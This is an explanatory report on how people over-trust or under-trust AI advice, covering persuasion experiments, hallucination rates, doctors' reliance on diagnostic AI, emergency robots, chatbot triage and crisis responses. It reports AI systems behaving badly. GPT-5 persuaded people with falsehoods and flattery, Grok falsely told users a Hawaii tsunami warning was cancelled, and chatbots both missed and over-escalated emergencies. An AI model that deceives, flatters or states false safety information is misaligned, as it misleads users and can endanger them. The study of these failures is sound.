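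Persuasion rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Jones and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade as effectively as it could and allowed it to state falsehoods. An assistant that has made an honest mistake may back down when the user objects. The AI advisers backed down in only 4% of conversations, but when they did, their success with people who disagreed fell from 71% to 8%. The experiments therefore resemble political or commercial persuasion more than ordinary error. The first three used psychology students at one American university. The fourth used American adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback, so the experiments don't show how older adults would do without it. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and five short conversations in one sitting may not reflect how people respond to AI advice over months of use.

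### Fluent wording and flattery

In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line message stating that a particular answer was correct. In the final round, 17% of them accepted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The 17% is close to the rate across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, where people gave in to wrong advice about 20% of the time. So people may tend to resist a bare recommendation but still give in to a chatbot that can explain itself and answer objections. In the film experiments a short reply was enough, perhaps because participants had not yet committed to an answer.

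Human advisers given the same instructions as OpenAI's GPT-5 were less persuasive. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. About half of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, but this belief had no significant effect on whether they changed their minds. At least in this experiment, what the adviser wrote seems to have mattered more than whether participants thought it was an AI. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were persuaded as often as the rest, while those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted slightly more.

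People usually show how sure they are when they give advice, and listeners weigh the advice accordingly. The psychologist Clara Colombatto points out in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that these cues are missing from AI advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

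Flattery seems to lower resistance further. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds that it would succeed were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to a 71% chance instead of 50%. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly have been a response to people who were already easy to persuade. Flattery is also not essential, since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering, agreeable replies 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the model's competence and integrity more, so an assistant can seem loyal simply by agreeing with its user.

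### "AI" is too broad a category to trust

People often judge a new system by what they expect of AI in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to tell truth from lies in transcripts of a game show. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Their accuracy recovered once the researchers told them how good the adviser was.

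The leading models of autumn 2026 differed so much in how often they guessed that no single level of trust could suit them all. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the test questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

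Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4% of them and gives one or two wrong answers, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. A person who trusted any AI to be right nine times in ten would over-trust the first model and under-trust the second, and might not be able to tell the models apart by how their answers are worded.

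A low guessing rate does not make a model knowledgeable. The lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Rates also depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, later the same afternoon, as 2%, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, a much higher figure because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. A user's opinion of the model could therefore depend on which figure they saw.

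### Is it irrational to follow a system that is usually right?

When an AI assistant is right more often than its user and its errors have no visible pattern, the user's best policy is to follow its advice every time. Following wrong advice once therefore does not show that the person reasoned badly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiments avoid this problem because the advice was nearly always wrong, so following it cannot have been sensible delegation. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants had no way of knowing that this model was bad at film details. Several better models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people who relied on one of them in the same way would have done well. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, likewise treats trust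 in AI as something people have to calibrate with limited information.

The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were also not obviously foolish to give up their own answers for those of an assistant with no known record. On average, their answers were no better than coin tosses, and across the four experiments, even the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time.

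Some of what people did cannot be defended this way. In the first experiment, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen get all four questions wrong, when about 40% would have switched by chance. With only two options, an adviser that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right, since people can choose the other answer. Players in Klingbeil and colleagues' game acted against their own assessment, and some of the resulting losses fell on people who had not chosen to trust the AI.

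When people in the film experiments were paid for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right. If they had been consulting it because they judged it more accurate than themselves, the payments should have made them consult it at least as often. The result suggests that some of them had been following it because it was easy.

A system's average accuracy also justifies following it only when the user has no better information about the particular case and no easy way to get it. The woman in the car had a radio. Even if the chatbot's routes were right 98 times in 100, a wrong one could kill her, so it would have been worth listening to the radio for a minute.

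## Why do people reject AI advice that would have helped?

The man by the river went back to bed partly because an earlier alert had been a false alarm. In forecasting experiments with money at stake, people likewise became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make mistakes, even though their own mistakes were larger.

### What one visible mistake costs a machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this reaction. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. Their task was to predict how real applicants had ranked among their classmates, using a few facts such as test scores and work experience. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were. Another saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether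 their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. In two studies with a more accurate model, people ranked US states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing its results still made them less likely to choose it.

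Seeing results lowered people's confidence in the model more than their confidence in their own forecasts. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who saw no results and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without results and 2.47 after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's. That smaller drop may be due to chance.

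High expectations may be part of the reason. In the airline task, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six right. But some people became less willing to bet on the model after seeing it err, even though they still thought it was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. They may be right about a fixed formula, but this was a poor reason to choose their own forecasts, because they got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so couldn't learn from their mistakes.

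### Why other experiments find that people favour algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and then got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved theirs 30%. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would therefore move to about 150 in the first group and 147 in the second. People also preferred algorithmic advice when predicting pop-chart positions, and even when predicting how attractive one person would find another. Researchers in the field who were asked to forecast the attraction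 result expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer the model or to be indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

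People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use too little of it. In another experiment, the algorithm drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person chosen at random from those 314. Logg and colleagues calculate that participants should have given the algorithm's advice a weight of 100% and the person's advice 50%. Participants actually gave them 34% and 24%, so they relied more on the algorithm than on the person but fell further short of the best weight for it.

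The kind of decision also matters. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that consumers avoid algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective. But *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-analysed one of the medical studies and found that patients preferred a human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. People may therefore accept a system's advice more readily after seeing a summary of its record than after watching it make individual errors, though no experiment described here compared the two directly.

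### How bad the mistake was, and when it happened

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to work with an AI tool that flagged dangerous images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social-media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images, and the tool made either no mistakes or one false alarm. The false alarm was minor or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

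Trust was lowest when the last mistake was severe, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when it was minor. The significant differences in direct comparisons between groups were all in the military role.

Everyone who saw a mistake saw the same accuracy, 13 out of 14. A severe mistake is a good reason to be warier of a system, because it raises the action threshold. The timing of a mistake should matter only if the system is getting worse, which one mistake can't show. Participants rated their trust, which may not predict what they would do.

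Some participants who saw an early mistake changed their minds as the correct answers accumulated. One described the shift as "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But they kept watching because they were in an experiment. Someone who gives up on a real product after a bad first answer will not see the next thirteen answers, and may never learn that a later version is better. Under-trust can therefore last, like over-trust, because people stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.

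### Doctors and diagnostic advice

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combines six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopies. Each recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI and then gave a final diagnosis. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their minds 28% of the time. The pooled odds imply that about two doctors refused a right correction for every one who accepted it, while about five kept a right diagnosis against wrong advice for every one who gave it up. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse (rejecting right advice) is more common and more consequential than misuse (following wrong advice) in this setting.

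In the pooled results from Cabitza and colleagues, AI advice raised doctors' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives 2. They also report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%, but that figure understates how well the doctors did. When the doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the case counted as a success only if the doctor's confidence rose.

The rates at which doctors rejected the AI's advice also did not match how much it could help them. In the X-ray study, the AI was less accurate than the average doctor, yet doctors deferred to it in 44% of disagreements, the highest rate of the six. Radiologists reading knee scans deferred in 13%. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so the 44% figure is uncertain.

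Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found even stronger resistance among 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. When their first rating was wrong and the AI's was right, they corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. That figure is low partly because the scoring counted a move from "probably benign" to the middle of the scale as still wrong. Even so, the advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point, while copying the AI would have raised it by 15.

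Those systems gave only a verdict. Large language models can discuss a whole case, but early results were also disappointing. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made almost no difference, although GPT-4 alone did far better. The trial did not test why. Some doctors may have dismissed good advice, but others may have asked the wrong questions.

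| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Küper and colleagues, 2025 | 64% | 65% | 79% (set by the researchers) |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy*, 2026 | 71% | 83% | – |

More recent trials of language models have had better results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians used a system that compared its reasoning with theirs and commented on the disagreements. They scored 7 to 10 points higher than with their usual resources, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone was not statistically significant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians adopted the right advice in 64% of the cases they had first got wrong. These trials used different cases and scoring,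 so they do not establish a trend. They also used prepared cases, so nobody's health depended on the doctors' answers.

In the 2026 study, physicians accepted more advice when it had a supporting citation, but they were worse at telling good advice from bad. They adopted right advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one, but they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d*′), the ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.0 without citations and 0.35 with them. The criterion (*c*) moved from 0.9, a strong lean towards rejection, to −0.6, a lean towards acceptance.

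### Holding on to a first answer

One explanation for these refusals is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from an answer they have already given. *From Tool to Teammate* partially tests this by comparing clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, which is not a significant difference. If anchoring were the main obstacle, the first group should have done much better. However, this system was designed to highlight disagreements, so anchoring may matter more with ordinary advice.

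People can hold more firmly to a wrong first answer when another source agrees with it. In the May 2026 study *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams. Each team gave its own answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then decided. The advice raised accuracy from 43% to 82%, though teams missed correct help more often than they were misled. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right.

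When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, compared with 3.9% overall. The switching rates suggest that these percentages do not all have the same denominator, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. A second AI can still worsen under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because a team that wants to keep its answer needs only one AI to agree with it.

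In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking, and teams could mute them. Given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. But teams muted an AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in only 18%, though the early mutes came almost ten questions too soon on average. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. A visible mistake therefore doesn't always make people abandon an AI too soon, especially when its errors keep hurting them.

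### Professional pride and blame

People may also resist advice that threatens their standing as experts. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues were more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience tended to trust the AI less and rely on it less. Yet without the AI, those with more than five years' experience were only slightly more accurate than the rest (64.1% compared with 63.5%).

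None of these studies measured professional pride. The security professionals discounted advice from people too, so overconfidence could explain their behaviour as well as pride could. Some experts also have less to gain from AI. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke treatment, found that AI support raised junior specialists' rate of correct decisions from 67% to 83%, but expert specialists did not improve significantly.

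Fear of blame can lead doctors to reject AI advice even when they believe it. Malpractice law often compares a doctor's conduct with what competent colleagues would have done, so a mistake is easier to defend if the doctor followed custom. Suppose the usual treatment works for 60% of patients and an AI recommends an unusual one that works for 70%. Suppose also that a failure brings the doctor three times as much blame if the treatment was unusual. If we count the blame for a failure of the usual treatment as 1, the expected blame is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for following the AI and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for following custom. Even a doctor who fully trusts the AI therefore has a reason to choose the treatment that is less likely to help the patient.

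Patients' attitudes may add to the pressure. Research that Dietvorst and Bartels cite found that people prefer doctors who make decisions without consulting an algorithm.

### When is refusal justified?

Rejecting advice is sensible when a person has good enough evidence against it. The AI in the dermatology study was right in 19 of 24 cases (79%). If the AI's errors and a dermatologist's are independent, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a dermatologist who disagrees with the AI should overrule it only when justifiably more than 79% sure of being right. In the study, when only one of them was right, it was the AI 71% of the time.

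When to reject AI advice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the AI says "malignant", a dermatologist should overrule it only when about 99% sure that the lesion is benign. If the AI says "benign", the dermatologist should order a biopsy anyway if they think the chance of cancer is at least 16%. A dermatologist who often ignores the AI's reassurances and almost never ignores its warnings may therefore be using it well, but a score that treats all rejections alike would not show this.

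A doctor who disagrees with an AI can defer to it, overrule it or ask a colleague, according to Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma. *AI and XAI second opinion* describes a dispute about when the doctor needs to ask a colleague. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI give the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion even when the AI agrees, because it may be endorsing the doctor's mistake, a problem called false confirmation.

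The dermatology results give an idea of how often this could happen. The doctor's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong in about 3,400 cases, and both were wrong in 16% of these. Calling in a colleague only after a disagreement would have missed those errors. Reviewing every case would have caught some of them but required nearly three times as many reviews.

Some people refuse AI advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Participants in the study by Freel and colleagues objected that an AI can't take moral or legal responsibility for harm, and many wanted a human to have the final say. A patient can hold that view while accepting that the AI is right more often. This isn't algorithm aversion, because the patient isn't mistaken about which adviser performs better. But patients who refuse an AI's diagnosis on principle take the extra risk themselves, whereas doctors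 who do so impose it on people who may not share the principle.

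## What happens when the public turns to machines for guidance in an emergency?

In the forecasting experiments, people turned away from a model after watching it make mistakes. But in an experiment presented in 2016, Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated a fire and found that people followed a robot they had just watched get lost. Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that people may follow a faulty machine into danger.

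### The robot in the smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers each followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. The robot was brightly coloured, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher. On the way, it led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the conference-room door was shut, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it navigate badly.

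If only 80% of people would follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still all follow it about one time in 18. The true share is therefore probably above 80%, but it need not be 100%.

It is less clear that they were wrong to follow the robot. It pointed to a real exit, and the way they had come in was full of smoke. Someone who ignored the robot might have gone the same way just to avoid the smoke. The main experiment shows that the robot's poor record did not stop people from following it, but not that the robot led them to a worse choice than they would have made alone.

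The remaining 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, yet people still followed it when the alarm sounded. In the harshest version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. People began to question it, but some still obeyed, and most did not take the safe way out, which was the way they had come in. This is much better evidence of over-reliance, though it comes from only a handful of people.

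Robinette and colleagues suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more willing to obey it under time pressure. In earlier simulations with more than 1,000 participants and no realistic emergency, most people stopped following a robot after it made a mistake. Time pressure might explain the difference, but the settings differed in other ways. The volunteers in the building knew that researchers had supplied the robot and may have assumed they were supposed to follow it.

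The volunteers may also not have believed the fire was real. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, acknowledge that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment. Volunteers who thought they were safe would have seen no risk in following the robot. A lack of better information is a weaker explanation for why they followed it, because they already knew one way out, even if it was smoky.

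Wagner and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment that could separate some of these explanations, but their 2022 paper reports no results. The robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them choose their own way out of one building. This should weaken any feeling that the researchers want them to follow the robot. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire breaks out or a gunman appears. In the fire scenario, bystanders collapse in the smoke while the robot leads participants away from clearly marked exits.

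*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes an experiment in which nearly 70 people in a real building chose between following a robot to an unfamiliar exit and leaving the way they came. It also describes a simulation in which people could follow either the robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. A robot may therefore have the most influence over someone who is alone with it.

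Some engineers now think robots should not guide people at all. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (Zhou, Hunt and Bode, 2026) gives over-trust and legal liability as reasons to build robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead. In its virtual hotel evacuation, 56 participants most liked robots that pulled aside and least liked those that took the shortest path to the exit.

### Chatbots in a tsunami, a wildfire and a mountain rescue

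Many people already have a chatbot on their phone. In July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led to tsunami warnings around the ocean. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, Grok, the chatbot that users of the social network X can question by tagging it in a post, repeatedly told them that Hawaii's warning was over. In one post it wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3.23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". The centre had issued the warning at 2.43 p.m. and kept it in force until after 10.30 p.m., and the waves did not arrive until the evening.

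Four minutes after that claim, Grok gave another user the correct answer, that evacuations were under way. Two neighbours asking at nearly the same time could have received opposite answers, with no reason to suspect it.

People also complained that the AI summaries in Google's search results misstated the warnings for Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, so ordinary searchers may not have seen the same summary. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that a dedicated alert was now showing. The danger passed without major damage, and The Star does not mention anyone who stayed in a danger zone because of either system.

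A false cancellation can do harm even when people have some doubt about it. Suppose, as for the man by the river, that a warning means a 1 in 10 chance of disaster and that leaving is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 in 50. Then anyone more than 80% sure that the cancellation is genuine should stay at home, because a less than 20% chance that the warning still stands puts the chance of disaster below 1 in 50. A reply that names the responsible authority and gives the time to the minute could easily make people that sure.

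California's fire agency, Cal Fire, offers a chatbot that the governor's office said would give people "near-real-time emergency information". When journalists tested it for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot*, it correctly listed the active fires but could not tell users about evacuation orders. Asked who issues those orders, it sometimes correctly answered that law enforcement does and sometimes said it didn't know. Asked whether the Ranch Fire was contained, it gave a six-day-old figure of 50%, when the fire was by then 85% contained. It listed what to pack in an "evacuation kit", but when asked about a "go bag", it only gave a link or said it was not sure.

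The Markup does not identify anyone who was harmed. Cal Fire spokesman Issac Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer evacuation questions. He said he and a team of about four had tested it before launch with questions they expected the public to ask.

The woman fleeing the wildfire would have learned less from this chatbot than from the radio, but it would have been safer than the one she asked, because a wrong answer may stop people from looking elsewhere, as they usually do when they get no answer. The old containment figure happened to make the fire seem worse than it was, but six-day-old information about open roads could have made her situation seem safer than it was.

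On 31 August 2026, rangers reached three stranded hikers who had spent the night in a steep canyon on Mount Shasta in California. The hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and for what to pack, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The sheriff's office said that Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, and called their use of it a "critical misstep". ABC News does not quote the hikers' questions or Gemini's replies, so it is hard to judge how bad the advice was.

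The timetable suggests that Gemini was at most part of the problem. The novice hikers set out for the summit at 3 a.m. on a climb they expected to take eight hours. They reached the top at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They came down in the dark, one injured his knee, and they strayed off the route even though they had phoned the sheriff's dispatcher for directions. Supplies for an eight-hour climb would not have been enough for this trip, no matter who recommended them. Gemini may never have mentioned the noon deadline. If it did, the hikers ignored that good advice while following its poor advice about food.

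### Asking a chatbot how urgent an illness is

Many more people consult chatbots about illness than about tsunamis. A poll cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Some of those users will have had an emergency without knowing it, which makes the chatbot's reply a form of triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care.

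*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with members of the public, a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, then rated the care the patient needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance and named the conditions they had in mind. Some had to consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

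| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 45% | under 45% | under 45% |

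The first three rows show where participants missed out on the model's help. Of every 100 participants, about 95 could have heard a relevant condition from the model if they had given it the whole description. About 69 did hear one, and fewer than 35 wrote one down. So roughly a quarter never got a right answer that the model could have given, and at least another third got one but did not use it.

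Under-reliance means rejecting good advice, so it does not describe a person who leaves out a symptom and gets a poor answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts, so it is unfair to blame only the user.

Participants also had trouble using the right answer when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Participants could not tell which suggestions were right, though they were apparently not rejecting AI advice in general.

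Some answers were wrong. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Models working alone named relevant conditions far more often than the people using them did, but the gap was smaller for choosing the right level of care, the decision that matters most in an emergency. The models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time on average, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant. People who used a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but were worse at naming relevant conditions. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

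The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and the three models it tested are now far behind the best. The participants were also not ill, frightened or in pain. Better models may ask better questions, but high scores in tests without people would not prove that they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, these chose the right care 57% of the time, compared with 43% for the people in the study. The simulated results also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

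### How often do newer systems miss an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of a trip to the emergency department.

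That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers wrote four descriptions and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of strokes and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. It seems to recognise obvious emergencies more reliably than those still developing, but two conditions are too few to estimate how often it would miss emergencies in general.

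The under-triage rate also depends on how researchers ask for the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the basic versions of the same four descriptions. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers reworded the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%.

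In every one of those free-text misses, however, the model advised care on the same day. The scale had no such option, so the graders counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". In another experiment, with a differently written asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models each chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in their own words. Neither format gives a reliable estimate of how many emergencies a chatbot would miss in ordinary use.

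In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on the patient checking or reporting something. That is sensible if the patient does it and replies. But many participants in the study by Bean and colleagues did not give the model the facts it needed, and someone struggling to breathe may be even less able to do so.

Tests in psychiatry have found fewer missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The test messages contained every relevant fact and were typically over 560 words long, so the result is closer to what a chatbot can do with an ideal user than to what happens at home. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 wrong answers, so their stated confidence would not have helped a user spot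 the errors.

In their other 763 errors, the chatbots were all too cautious. That caution is justified if a missed emergency is more than 33 times as bad as a needless escalation, at least with the test's equal mix of urgent and routine cases. Emergencies are rarer in ordinary use, so there would be many more false alarms for each missed emergency, and people may learn to ignore the warnings.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always follow urgent advice. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes a study in which 53% of patients whom a triage tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours. Some may have relied too little on good advice, while others may have rightly judged the tool overcautious.

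Chatbots should also be compared with the services people would otherwise use. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five test emergencies. The British health service's online symptom checker recommended a phone call with a nurse instead of the emergency department for one of them, a sudden eye condition that can cause blindness. Five cases are too few to rank the systems. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, Xi (2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which a purpose-built AI symptom checker left patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care.

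### When someone in a mental-health crisis confides in a chatbot

A person thinking about suicide may never ask how urgent the situation is, so the chatbot has to recognise the danger and then say something useful. In October 2026, TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* reported on new research which found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

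Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they tested 25 models in *DistressBench*. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one specified step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service.

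Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which the model missed a step, and found that 94.5% still offered some route to a human being and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no route correspond to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). This figure excludes the roughly one third of conversations in which the model did not meet every recognition criterion, where the help may have been worse.

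The scores are also hard to interpret as quality of care, because longer replies had room for more of the listed items and so tended to score higher. The best model met 88% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and typically wrote 747 words. The median model met 71%, and the median length was 320 words. Someone in acute distress might do better with a shorter message. Most models hardly ever added safety disclaimers. Apart from that, the typical model was weakest at calming the situation, where it met only 46% of the criteria.

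A safeguard can also fail because of details that have nothing to do with the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health would show its banner for a suicide crisis line. One invented patient described suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. They point out that users cannot learn when to rely on a safeguard this unpredictable.

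NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. When a person tells nobody else, the chatbot's reply may be the only thing that directs them to help. DistressBench can score whether a reply contains a phone number, but it cannot measure how many people would call, because its users are fictional.

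## When do people ignore AI warnings and forecasts that are right?

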